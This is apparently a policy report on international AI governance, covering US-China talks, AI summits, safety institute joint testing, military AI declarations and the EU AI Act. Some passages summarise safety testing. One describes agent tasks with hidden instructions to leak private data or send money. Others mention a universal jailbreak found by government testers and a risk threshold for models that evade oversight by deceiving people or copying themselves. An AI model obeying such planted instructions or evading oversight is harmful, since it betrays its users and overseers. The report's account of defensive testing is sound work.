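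### The case for talks between two powers

American and Chinese companies develop most frontier models, so their governments can act on many of the risks directly. R. David Edelman, a former American official, made this case in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026). For seven years he has taken part in an unofficial dialogue on AI and national security between Brookings and Tsinghua University in Beijing. He said the dialogue had survived on "mutual interest" without mutual trust. Both countries fear that terrorists or criminals could use AI for biological attacks or hacking, and that AI could draw the two countries into an unintended conflict.

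Edelman also argued that AI is developing too fast for governments to keep up and that international organisations may be even slower. He pointed out that the United States and the Soviet Union managed to discuss nuclear dangers throughout the Cold War. His colleague Ryan Hass blamed the failure in Geneva on poor preparation, because the two sides arrived with different expectations. More participants would make it harder to agree on an agenda in advance.

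MacCarthy and Schonander want the talks to be narrower than either government has suggested in public. Specialists would meet regularly to compare how they test models for a short list of dangers: hacking, help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and errors that could damage critical infrastructure. Each side would adopt whatever it found useful without waiting for the other to do the same. The idea of such "parallel" action comes from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. As a precedent, they cite 2024, when President Joe Biden and Xi each affirmed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, and neither made that policy conditional on the other's.

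The commentary would exclude export controls from American talks with China, along with pressure on China to stop publishing its models and any Chinese request for access to American ones. It specifically rejects a trade in which China gets better chips for restraining its open models. Excluding chips would also protect allies, although the commentary does not present it that way. Dutch and Japanese ministers would have less reason to fear that Washington will bargain away a policy for which their companies gave up sales.

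Other specialists want more from the talks. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, hopes for agreements that would constrain Chinese AI development and place modest limits on American capabilities, though he also wants export controls kept separate. The analyst Paul Triolo proposes a crisis mechanism with agreed red lines on matters such as cyber operations and model theft. The September incident channel provides part of what Triolo proposes, and Bessent's exchange of testing methods resembles what MacCarthy and Schonander recommended. But Bessent also speaks for the administration on trade and chips, which makes the separation they want harder to maintain.

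### The case for including allies

The United States could consult its allies without including them in its talks with China, and the case for consulting them is stronger than the case for including them. Suppose a Chinese model helps criminals attack hospital computers in several countries, and Beijing uses the new channel to warn Washington. The channel does not require either government to warn Osaka or Rotterdam. An arrangement to pass on such alerts would take little effort and would not require a third delegation.

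Allies also have knowledge the talks could use. Britain's AI Security Institute has tested American models before release, so it could help judge whether the testing methods the two powers exchange work. If the talks ever move from sharing methods to limiting development, Washington would give allies more reason to enforce the limits by consulting them before settling the terms.

If American allies joined the talks, Beijing might object to facing several of them at once and ask for partners of its own, and officials might say less about their weaknesses in front of a larger audience. Taiwan could not attend. MacCarthy and Schonander suggest adding other countries gradually, through networks of specialist regulators. Edelman described many poorer countries as feeling that they are "receivers, not givers" of AI rules, and these countries would also have to wait to join.

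The missile negotiations of the 1980s are a precedent for consulting allies who do not attend. The United States negotiated with the Soviet Union alone over intermediate-range missiles, but discussed its positions with NATO allies in a special consultative group. Japan, which was outside NATO, objected to a plan that would have let the Soviet Union keep 100 warheads on such missiles in Asia. The treaty that the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1987 eliminated these missiles worldwide. Japan's objections were only one of the reasons, but they show that a government can influence a negotiation it does not attend.

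### How well the fear of abandonment fits

Japan has had a worse surprise of this kind. In July 1971 President Richard Nixon announced that he would visit China, and Japan's prime minister, Eisaku Sato, learned of the plan only minutes before the announcement. Japan went on to establish diplomatic relations with Beijing in September 1972, more than six years before the United States did.

The reaction in November 2026 partly fits Snyder's account of abandonment. Japan sought reassurance, received it within hours and promised closer ties with Washington. It had little opportunity to repeat its move of 1972. Takaichi left Shenzhen without formal talks with Xi, after more than a year of strained relations, according to Japan Today's *Takaichi leaves China without summit with Xi on APEC sidelines*. But Japanese officials described a fear of regular summits among three great powers, and Kihara's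 and Takaichi's remarks concerned the alliance, Ukraine and the international order. Those remarks are weak evidence that the AI talks themselves caused alarm.

South Korea fits less well. Lee wanted the great powers to discuss the peninsula and asked for China's help, so he had less to fear from the meetings than from an outcome that ignored Korean interests. A government in this position wants a say in the negotiations more than a promise that its ally won't negotiate with the rival.

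Abandonment also explains little about the allies' grievance over the H200 sale. The United States did not threaten to withdraw protection from the Netherlands or Japan, and the sale did not affect their own access to American chips. Their grievance is closer to the one in Drezner's account of the grain embargo, in which exporters that kept to the restrictions lost sales to others that did not. In the H200 case, the United States had organised the restrictions itself and then reopened part of its own trade.

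Better relations between Washington and Beijing can also ease an ally's fear of entrapment. In 2023 Dutch and Japanese officials worried that joining the American export controls would provoke Chinese retaliation. A lasting truce would make retaliation less likely, which would benefit their companies even if no one had consulted them about the terms.

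## Summits, safety institutes and declarations on military AI

Governments outside the American-Chinese talks can still try to influence AI rules by signing declarations at larger meetings and by testing AI models themselves. Between 2023 and 2026 they met at four AI summits and three summits on military AI, and several set up safety institutes that now work as a network. None of these arrangements could compel an American developer to do anything, so any influence had to come from persuasion, shared evidence or skills that developers and the American government wanted.

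### Four AI summits

Britain held the first AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. It limited attendance to about 100 people and focused on the risks of frontier models. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK Government, 2023), the signatories, including the United States and China, recognised a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to write national policies, which could differ.

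| Summit | Signatories | United States | Britain | China | Main promises |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | Yes | Shared evidence on frontier risks, support for a research network |
| Seoul leaders, May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | No | A network of safety institutes |
| Seoul ministers, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | No | Proposals on thresholds for severe risk |
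| Paris, February 2025 | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | No | No | Yes | A platform for public-interest AI, research on AI's effects on jobs |
| Delhi, February 2026 | 89 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund | Yes | Yes | Yes | Support for voluntary initiatives |

China attended the ministers' meeting in Seoul but did not join their statement, according to MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024). IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) reports that three countries included in the declaration's total joined in the days after the summit.

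The Seoul ministers' promise is the easiest to check because it had a target date. According to *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (Australian Government, 2024), they planned to identify the threshold at which a frontier model would pose a severe risk unless its developer added safeguards, and they hoped to have proposals ready before the Paris summit. Their examples included a model that could help terrorists make chemical or biological weapons, and one that could escape human oversight by deceiving people or copying itself. The version of the Paris declaration published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) includes praise for the Seoul meeting but sets no thresholds.

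Companies did better than governments at setting risk thresholds. At Seoul, a group of AI developers had separately promised to publish the thresholds at which they would consider a model's risks intolerable. Many had done so by the Paris summit, according to CSIS's *France’s AI Action Summit*. Developers had therefore begun setting their own limits, which ministers had planned to help define.

Signatories of the Delhi declaration agreed to even less. *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (Embassy of India, Belgrade, 2026) uses the word "voluntary" ten times and never mentions "safety". Governments only "take note" of most of the initiatives it lists. Russia, Iran and Cuba endorsed it alongside the United States, so endorsement reveals little about what any of these governments will do.

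Velasco, Schuler and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Future of the AI Summit Series* that each summit's host sets its own agenda and that the series has only an improvised secretariat. Because no permanent staff follow up on promises, a promise made at one summit can easily lapse before the next. Velasco and colleagues recommend a permanent secretariat and separate technical meetings, so that large public gatherings do not crowd out work on frontier models.

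### Why Washington and London refused the Paris text

France changed the purpose of the summits. It invited more than 1,000 people from over 100 countries, emphasised investment and wider use of AI, and announced €109 billion in pledged investment in France. The declaration called for inclusive and sustainable AI and backed plans for a UN dialogue and scientific panel on AI.

The Law Gazette reported that the American government declined to give its reasons for refusing. According to CSIS, American officials reportedly disliked the text's emphasis on multilateral cooperation and its references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. Vice President JD Vance's speech in Paris is the closest thing to an official explanation. *JD Vance preaches innovation above all* (Nover, 2025) quotes him as saying that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety. Vance also warned that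 too much regulation could "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off".

Britain's stated objection was almost the opposite. A government minister, Baroness Twycross (2025), told a member of the House of Lords that Britain agreed with much of the declaration but thought it was too vague about global governance and avoided "harder questions" about national security. Britain did sign separate agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity at the summit.

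Many people suspected that London was following Washington. A spokesman for the prime minister denied it, saying "This isn't about the US", according to LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns* (2025). Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, found it hard to see what in the declaration the government disagreed with, according to BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*.

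Britain signed the Delhi declaration a year after refusing to sign the one in Paris, which weakens its explanation for the refusal. The Delhi text has no more practical detail about global governance and does not mention national security, so a government that refused the Paris text on principle would have had reason to refuse this one too. The obvious difference is that the United States signed in Delhi. This does not prove that Britain followed Washington's lead in Paris, since ministers may have decided that another refusal was not worth the trouble.

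The remaining members of the G7 (Canada, France, Germany, Italy and Japan) signed in Paris despite the American refusal, as did Australia and South Korea. The refusal may have had more effect on India, the next host. The Delhi text omits the Paris text's references to the UN, gender equality and the Sustainable Development Goals, and adds approving words about national sovereignty and "industry-led voluntary measures". But India had its own reasons to prefer a text about development and access, so American pressure is only one possible cause.

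### What the institutes learned by testing together

Britain founded the first safety institute around the time of the Bletchley summit, and the United States soon set up its own. At the Seoul summit, ten countries and the EU said they aimed to connect such institutes. The network began work in November 2024 with ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States.

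Just before the first meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested the same model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. They wanted to compare their methods, so they chose public tests that models already passed easily. The network's *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* reports the scores.

| Institute | School mathematics | Reading comprehension |
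|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9 percent, corrected to 96.2 | 77.5 |
| Britain | 94.8 percent | 73.3 |
| United States | 96.4 percent | 82.7 |

In the mathematics test, all three institutes showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. Singapore's first score was still more than six points below the American one. The teams compared their code and records and traced the gap to differences in how their software picked out the model's final answer and in the limits they had set on the length of its reasoning. Once they corrected for these differences, the gap almost disappeared.

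The reading test scores differed because the American team tried harder to get a good result. It asked the model to reason first and spent extra time improving its instructions, while the other two teams used basic ones. If a law required safeguards for any model that scored above 80 on this test, the same model would need them based on the American institute's result but not based on the British or Singaporean results. Governments that want a common threshold must first agree on a testing method, which a ministerial declaration cannot supply.

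The network's second joint test, reported in February 2025, examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages. Singapore, Japan and Britain led the work, according to *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (Australian Government, 2025). The United States is not on the list of participants.

The third test covered AI agents, which can use software tools to carry out a task. Singapore led one part, on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the other, on cybersecurity. The United States is again missing from the participants listed in *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026).

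Singapore's part used 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks asked the agent to do something harmful, such as find a fake passport. Others were innocent, but a file or web page the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction to send someone's private data or money to a stranger. A third group was ambiguous. For example, the agent might have to email someone who shared a name with several other people, and the safe response was to ask which one the user meant.

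One unnamed model handled about 46 percent of the tasks correctly, and a smaller one about 23 percent. In the network's earlier test of conversations, the best results had reached about 99 percent. Agents look much harder to make safe, but their failure rates overstate how often they caused harm, because an agent also failed if it refused an innocent task or could not work the tools. In English, about 30 percent of innocent tasks went wrong during execution. The institutes ran each combination of model and language only once.

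The researchers also asked two other AI models to grade the agents' behaviour. The better grader disagreed with human graders on 15 to 36 percent of tasks, depending on the language, and both were usually too lenient. This finding is useful for what Seah and colleagues say was the main aim, learning how to test agents. A government that relied on automatic grading to save money would miss some failures.

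### A network without "safety" in its name

The institutes gradually dropped the word "safety" from their names. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute days after the Paris summit. The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. In December the institutes' international network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as its coordinator, according to the UK Government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The United States remained a member.

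The new name describes a narrower purpose. In 2024 the founders spoke of monitoring harms and sharing information about models' risks. The network now concentrates on measuring what AI systems can do, whether or not the results concern a danger. A government hostile to talk of "AI safety" can join such work more comfortably, and the change may have helped keep the United States in the network.

The AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists points on which members agree, including that testers should state their aim in advance, report their uncertainty and describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the work. Members had not agreed on how much to publish when a test reveals a dangerous ability, or on how to test a complete product instead of the model inside it.

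In July 2026 the network met in Seoul and finished its first guidance for independent testers. According to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the guidance builds on a document from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which houses the American centre. The United States supplied much of the starting point for the common method, though it had missed two of the three joint tests, and allies gained a say in how to develop the method further.

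### What Britain's technical skill has bought

Britain is the best test of whether expertise gives a smaller ally influence, because it has invested early and heavily in its safety institute. No British law obliges American developers to hand over their models. They do so because the institute finds problems they want to know about, and because its approval helps them reassure customers and governments.

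In late 2024 the British and American AI safety institutes jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before the companies released them. The British institute still had early access in 2026, when it helped test Fable 5.

Government testing changed some technical decisions. In September 2025 OpenAI said that the British institute had sent it more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in the safeguards of ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks on the internet, and that some of the reports had led to fixes. Anthropic said that government testers had found a universal jailbreak that led it to redesign part of its safeguards. Both companies were describing their own openness to criticism, so they had an interest in giving the testers credit. There is no publicly known case of a developer cancelling a release because of the British institute's findings.

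Britain has also influenced the evidence that other governments use. At the Bletchley summit, it commissioned the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to write a report on the state of AI science, according to a government statement to the UK Parliament. The work became the *International AI Safety Report*. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) summarises a private discussion among specialists in July 2026. Some participants said that the report's main categories of risk (misuse, malfunction and risks to society as a whole) had appeared in Chinese AI law. If they are right, the report Britain commissioned has influenced how China, a rival of Britain's main ally, classifies the dangers of AI.

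Britain had much less influence over who could use the models. The institute's testing work did not exempt Britain from the June 2026 ban on foreign access to Anthropic's models. The prime minister's office asked the White House for an exemption, according to *Cut off from the world's most powerful AI, Britain leans on Trump* (Ingham, 2026). There is no sign that Britain got one before the ban ended for everybody.

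The dispute over the institute's early access that September and October is a more useful test, because it concerned Britain directly. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, calls the White House's reversal a big win for the UK. Britain got what it wanted, but the reason is uncertain. American officials may have valued the institute's work, or they may only have wanted to end a quarrel with a close ally.

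The United States also needs British testers less than it once did. In May 2026 its own testing centre signed agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, and it already had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. Britain can still offer a second opinion and additional staff. It could threaten to withdraw that help, but doing so would end its own early access to the models and only inconvenience the United States.

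### Declarations on military AI

Allied support looked more valuable in military AI, where the United States began by trying to spread its own policy. In February 2023 it published a political declaration on the responsible military use of AI and autonomy, drawing on rules the Pentagon already applied to itself. The declaration asked governments to review weapons for compliance with international law, put senior officials in charge of the riskiest uses, test systems throughout their working lives and keep the ability to switch them off.

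The declaration was not legally binding, and American forces had to change little to comply with it. Allied signatures brought an American policy closer to being an international standard. By November 2024, 58 countries had endorsed the declaration, including the United States but not China or Russia.

Washington announced the declaration at the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in The Hague. REAIM is a separate series of meetings that the Netherlands and South Korea started. Companies and researchers also attend, but Natorski (2025) finds in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that states still set the agenda and decide what to promise in this kind of AI diplomacy.

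| Text | Endorsements | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call to action, The Hague, February 2023 | About 60 countries | Yes | Yes |
| American political declaration, 2023 | 58 countries by November 2024 | Yes | No |
| Blueprint for action, Seoul, September 2024 | About 60 countries | Yes | No |
| Pathways to action, A Coruña, February 2026 | 35 of the 85 countries attending | No | No |

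The call to action in The Hague was easy to support. It warned that AI would "drastically impact the future of military operations" and encouraged countries to develop their own policies. The Seoul blueprint went further, saying that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. China declined to endorse it, although Xi affirmed the same principle alongside Biden two months later. China evidently did not object to the principle, and may have preferred to agree to it in a private negotiation with an equal.

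The text from A Coruña, Spain, contained 20 principles on subjects including human responsibility for weapons, clear chains of command, testing and the training of personnel. It was no more binding than its predecessors, but support fell by about two-fifths. Britain, France, Germany, Canada, the Netherlands, South Korea and Ukraine signed.

Delegates gave Reuters several reasons why other governments did not sign. Strained relations between the United States and Europe had made some governments hesitant to sign any joint text. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described a prisoner's dilemma, in which each government sees the value of limits but does not want to restrain itself while its adversaries move quickly. Some states were also uneasy that the text was more specific than the earlier ones.

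The American refusal probably contributed to the decline, since a government that expects to fight alongside American forces has reason not to accept limits that the United States rejects. But most of the best-known signatories were close American allies, so the effect was far from uniform. Ukraine, which was at war and used AI weapons more than almost any other country, also signed, apparently seeing no conflict between the principles and its military needs.

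The United States could also change the policy its allies had endorsed. In June 2026, President Donald Trump ordered the Pentagon to update its directive on autonomous weapons within 90 days, according to Tanner and colleagues. The other signatories of the 2023 declaration had added legitimacy to an American policy, but the declaration gave them no right to be consulted and no influence over later versions of that policy.

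### The UN Global Dialogue

The UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on July 6 and 7, 2026. It was the first international meeting on AI to bring together all 193 member states. A new scientific panel of 40 experts presented a report estimating that the United States had about 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15 percent. The panel's leaders made no policy recommendations because they feared that recommendations would politicise its evidence.

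The American government had opposed giving the UN a larger role, and in September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the UN that the United States rejected centralised international control of AI. In February 2026 the General Assembly approved the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. Most allies again did not side with the United States. They had backed the dialogue and the panel in Paris a year earlier, and both went ahead despite the American objections.

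The United States still took part in Geneva, but it sent a working-level official, Katie Strickland, an adviser in the White House science office. She emphasised AI adoption, economic growth and uses of AI that preserve liberty. The EU's representative asked for a credible scientific baseline and warned against a race to the bottom. In consultations before the meeting, governments' first priority was helping countries that lack AI skills and infrastructure, while most other groups put safety first.

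Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) argues that the UN process cannot impose binding limits on the United States or China. It could help other countries agree on shared terms, comparable categories of risk and a common way to report incidents, which Costa Rica proposed to achieve by 2027. A small country could then use a safety report that a developer wrote for another government. Chatham House thinks Britain could organise this work because it has a strong research base and talks to both the United States and China.

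The dialogue will meet again in New York in May 2027. Participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise noted that it has no mandate to meet after that, and several thought that any multilateral forum would make more progress if the United States took part.

### When the leading developer does not sign

An American refusal matters least when governments promise to change their own conduct. The 35 countries that signed in A Coruña can test their weapons and train their officers whatever the United States does. Nine members of the institutes' network completed a demanding test of AI agents without American participation. Neither activity requires the US government's permission or access to an American company's newest model.

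Promises about frontier models depend heavily on the United States, because most of the leading developers are there. Other governments can agree on a threshold for severe risk, but they can't check whether an unreleased model has crossed it unless the developer or the US government lets them. The EU's large market gives its AI Act some force with these developers, but most signatories have too little buying power to demand disclosure on their own.

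Governments can also give a declaration some force through their purchasing. If the German and Dutch defence ministries required suppliers to prove that they had followed the A Coruña principles, an American arms maker would have to produce the evidence or lose the contracts. The declaration does not oblige any government to do this, and a ministry in urgent need of weapons might waive the requirement.

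An American signature also matters less than the attention to American refusals suggests. The United States joined the ministers' statement in Seoul, but the thresholds promised there did not appear in Paris. In February 2026 it endorsed the Delhi declaration, which calls access to AI resources "critical to enabling all countries" to develop and use AI. Less than four months later, it imposed the ban on foreign access to Anthropic's models.

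## Allies acting without the United States

Allies that cannot change American policy from inside an American-led coalition can look for influence elsewhere. The European Union relies on the size of its market, because any developer that wants to sell there must follow its AI Act. Canada, Britain and others want middle powers (states that have real capability or influence but are not superpowers) to share computing power, purchasing and expertise. Both efforts began before the June 2026 ban on foreign access to Anthropic's models, which made them more urgent.

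### What the EU requires of frontier developers

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks and be built into other companies' products. The term "general-purpose AI" entered regulation through this law, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026). Developers must document how they made such a model, give information to companies that build on it, publish a summary of the training data and have a policy for respecting copyright.

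Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The law presumes that a model carries this risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. About 5,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips could do that much in two months, so today's frontier models pass the threshold easily. Their developers must also:

1. notify the European Commission
2. test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave
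3. assess and reduce the systemic risks
4. report serious incidents
5. protect the model against theft and attack

These duties began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. It can demand information, test a model itself and fine the developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how developers can meet these duties. Its safety chapter covers the risks of AI helping with weapons of mass destruction or hacking, large-scale manipulation, and loss of human control. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed the code. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

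### American pressure and the EU's delays

American officials opposed European digital rules from the start of President Trump's second term. In February 2025 Trump signed a memorandum against the "overseas extortion" of American companies, threatening tariffs in response to foreign digital taxes and regulations. In April the American mission to the EU wrote to the Commission to object to the draft code of practice. In August Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital rules he considered discriminatory.

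The threats became more specific that winter. In November Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked lower American tariffs on steel and aluminium to changes in the EU's digital rules. In December the US trade office named European companies, including Mistral and SAP, that it might penalise in retaliation for European action against American companies. Most of these threats concerned European digital law in general, including rules on social media and competition, so it is hard to say how much Washington cared about the AI Act.

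The EU did delay or abandon some of its plans.

| Part of EU policy | Original start | What the EU did |
|---|---|---|
| Duties on developers of general-purpose models | August 2025 | Kept the date |
| Power to enforce those duties | August 2026 | Kept the date |
| Rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit | August 2026 | Postponed to December 2027 |
| Rules for high-risk AI inside regulated products | August 2027 | Postponed to August 2028 |
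| Separate law on compensation for harm caused by AI | Still a proposal | Withdrew it in February 2025 |

The Commission proposed the two postponements in November 2025, and the European Parliament and member states agreed to them in May 2026. More than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, had asked for more in July 2025, when they called for a two-year pause. France and Germany later backed a one-year postponement of the high-risk rules. The European bodies that write technical standards were also behind schedule, which left companies without detailed guidance on how to comply.

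European industry probably had more to do with the delay than American pressure did. The postponed rules mainly affect banks, employers and manufacturers, many of them European. The duties on frontier developers took effect on time, even though the American letter of April 2025 had attacked the code of practice for those duties. Most of the large American developers signed the code despite their government's objections. The postponements also did not satisfy Washington, since the trade office made its threats a month after the Commission proposed the delay.

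Some evidence does point to American influence. The Commission withdrew the compensation law in the same week that Vice President JD Vance, speaking in Paris, criticised excessive regulation. The Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, denied that American pressure was the reason. In November 2025 a senior EU official told the *Financial Times* that Brussels had been discussing adjustments to the AI Act with the Trump administration. American pressure may therefore have helped Europeans who already wanted a delay, much as foreign pressure helped factions inside each government at the Bonn summit of 1978.

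American pressure could matter more for enforcement than for the law itself. The Commission could leave the law unchanged but avoid fining an American developer during a trade dispute, and outsiders would struggle to find out why.

Britain has also kept some rules that Washington dislikes. Chatham House's *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* (2026) notes that Britain kept its digital services tax and in June 2026 banned children under 16 from social media, which drew a warning from the US Embassy. A technology agreement promising £150 billion of American investment was reportedly on hold by July. Chatham House does not say that the rules caused the delay, but a British minister considering new ones would have reason to worry about a possible link.

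### Whether companies apply EU rules elsewhere

Companies often follow EU rules worldwide because running two systems costs more than running one, a pattern scholars call the Brussels effect. Schwab and colleagues describe a disagreement about whether it applies to AI. When the EU passed its data protection law, many companies rebuilt the systems that store and process personal data, and had little reason to keep weaker ones for other countries. But much of the work under the AI Act is documentation, which a developer can prepare for European customers alone while selling the same model everywhere.

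A hypothetical developer faces two EU rules. The first requires a risk report that costs €2 million to write, and the developer gives it only to European customers. The second requires the developer to train a safeguard into the model. A separate European version would cost €200 million, but using the safeguard everywhere would cost only €50 million in lost sales outside Europe, so the developer applies it worldwide. If it earned less than €50 million in Europe, it would do better not to release the model there.

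The code of practice should have more influence abroad than the documentation rules because its safety measures apply to the model itself. But frontier developers tested their models for many of the same dangers before the code existed, so it is hard to tell what they do only because of European law.

### How other middle powers regulate AI

Schwab and colleagues looked for similar rules in twenty jurisdictions, including the EU, Britain, Canada, Japan, South Korea, India, Brazil and Kenya. They chose jurisdictions that influence how companies sell and use AI but have no frontier developer of their own. Mistral in France and Cohere in Canada train general-purpose models, but they fell below the survey's threshold of 10^26 computing operations.

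Between June 8 and July 30, 2026, five researchers examined laws, official guidance and national strategies, leaving out defence and national security. They recorded provisions on assessing systemic risk, testing models, prohibiting dangerous uses or abilities, and reporting serious incidents. They used the original texts, and AI models helped them extract much of the material. Before recording that a jurisdiction had no rule in one of these areas, they searched its official sources and showed the results to an outside expert.

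| What the survey counted | Result |
|---|---|
| Jurisdictions with provisions in at least three of the four areas | 16 of 20 |
| Jurisdictions with provisions in all four | 11 of 20 |
| Jurisdictions with more than one provision in every area | 5 of 20 |
| Provisions that are in binding law | 22 percent |
| Binding instruments that do not define general-purpose AI | About three-quarters |
| Jurisdictions outside the EU that legally require developers to evaluate their models | None |

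Most of these governments have written about the same dangers but have not placed legal duties on the companies that build the models. The duties they impose usually fall on companies that use AI, often through a regulator that already supervised those companies for another reason. Prohibitions cover what people do with AI nearly four times as often as what a system can do, so an authority usually cannot act until someone misuses a system.

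The survey's counts have limits because a short clause in a strategy and a detailed legal duty can each count as one provision, and because France, Germany and the EU count as three jurisdictions although EU law applies in all of them. Still, the lack of a binding evaluation duty outside the EU doesn't depend on how the researchers divided up the texts.

The policy analyst Anton Leicht thinks middle powers have misjudged what regulation can achieve. He argues that the EU has repeatedly delayed its AI law and that enforcing it against frontier developers is politically fragile. International agreements, he says, cannot bind an American government that treats control over its own AI development as a strategic necessity. European technology rules once spread abroad partly because few politicians elsewhere paid attention to them, but many now pay attention to rules on AI. Leicht recommends that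 middle powers concentrate on how people and companies use AI within their borders.

The survey supports Leicht's view that middle powers have little legal control over developers, and shows that most of the binding duties in their laws already concern the use of AI. It doesn't show that more ambitious laws would fail, because almost nobody has tried them. Schwab and colleagues want governments to fill the gaps in their own laws first, without waiting for an international agreement on which abilities to prohibit. Leicht's point about delay applies less to the EU's duties on frontier developers, which began on time, than to the rest of the act.

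### Carney's coalitions

Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, made the political case for cooperation among middle powers in a speech at Davos in January 2026. He argued that great powers were using economic ties as weapons, and that countries like Canada should strengthen themselves and form different coalitions for different problems, an approach he called "variable geometry". On AI, he did not want these countries to be "forced to choose between hegemons and hyperscalers" (the largest cloud companies, most of them American), according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Canada's AI Playbook*.

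Canada has particular reasons to want alternatives, since it is in a trade war with the United States and American companies have bought or hired away much of its AI talent. It has also moved away from broad regulation. A bill closer to the European model died in January 2025, and Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said the country would not "over-index" on regulation, CKOM reported. The government now combines publicly controlled computing power, laws against specific harms, and coalitions on particular issues.

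Carney's diplomacy has produced several agreements, some of which build on work from late 2025.

| Partner | What Canada agreed to |
|---|---|
| EU, December 2025 | Memorandums on AI and on digital credentials |
| EU, by June 2026 | Membership of SAFE, the EU's €150 billion programme for buying defence equipment |
| Britain, October 2026 | Sharing information on frontier risks and methods for evaluating AI |

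The AI memorandum with the EU covers the use of AI in important industries (Government of Canada, 2025). Canada was the first country outside Europe to join SAFE. Virkkunen told The Logic, a Canadian business publication, that she was encouraging EU members to spend 10 percent of their defence investment on technologies such as AI and quantum computing. *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (Cabinet Office, 2026) describes the October agreement, under which the two countries' safety institutes will also "explore" staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations, wording that does not commit either institute to a joint test.

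Carney, Finland's president Alexander Stubb and the EU have also taken their ideas to New Delhi, according to CEPS's *A 'Middle Power Coalition' and why this has become a global necessity* (2026). CEPS, a Brussels think tank, hopes to attract large democracies such as India and Brazil to such a coalition. Tapscott's *Middle Powers in the New Technology Order* (2026) reports that some Canadian foreign-policy experts outside government went further, urging Canada and the EU to outline a Middle Power Charter at their October summit in Montreal.

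Carney's approach has critics at home and abroad. The Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives points out that Canada presents itself as the anchor of a middle-power alternative but has no functioning AI law. Newman (2026) objects in *The table Carney wants a seat at?* that private companies, not states, are writing the rules of AI. Agreements between governments do little to answer this objection, since Canada and Britain still need developers' cooperation to test unreleased models.

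### What members would pool

Technology agreements among middle powers are increasing rapidly, according to the Quincy Institute's *Workarounding While the International Order Fractures*, which draws on a new database. The number of agreements is a poor measure of how much money or power members share. Several think tanks have therefore proposed more concrete forms of cooperation.

Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (September 2026) proposes a coalition built around Japan, South Korea and Europe. Members would jointly fund large training runs, some basic research, computing power, testing, energy and shared datasets. Companies and governments would then build their own products on this common base. The goal is to have enough alternatives that no single supplier could force a member to make political concessions.

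Brookings proposes that the coalition focus on AI for hospitals, electricity grids, ports and factories, where a government may care more about who controls a system than about its price. The coalition would avoid competing directly on chatbots because Chinese companies already offer models near the frontier at very low cost. It could begin with Noetra, a Japanese project to build AI models for robots and industry, in which 44 companies and organisations have invested. Factories could help train a shared model without sending their raw data to competitors.

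Members would receive access in proportion to their contributions, and large decisions would need a supermajority so that no single government could block them. Members would also promise to buy the results. To show why this matters, Brookings contrasts the aircraft maker Airbus, which had capital, binding orders from customers and responsibility for delivering a product, with Gaia-X, an attempt to connect European cloud providers. Gaia-X had a standards association and little money, and never produced a competitor to the American companies.

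This plan includes Britain only as a possible later member, but others want it to lead. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026), published in October, argues that more middle powers now see the need to cooperate and that Britain should help them. Chatham House's July article suggests that Britain could offer spare computing power to a common set of middle-power technologies and use its Sovereign AI Fund to support open-source developers in Europe and the Commonwealth. It also suggests that NATO members could make their cloud systems compatible so that they could buy together and change suppliers more easily.

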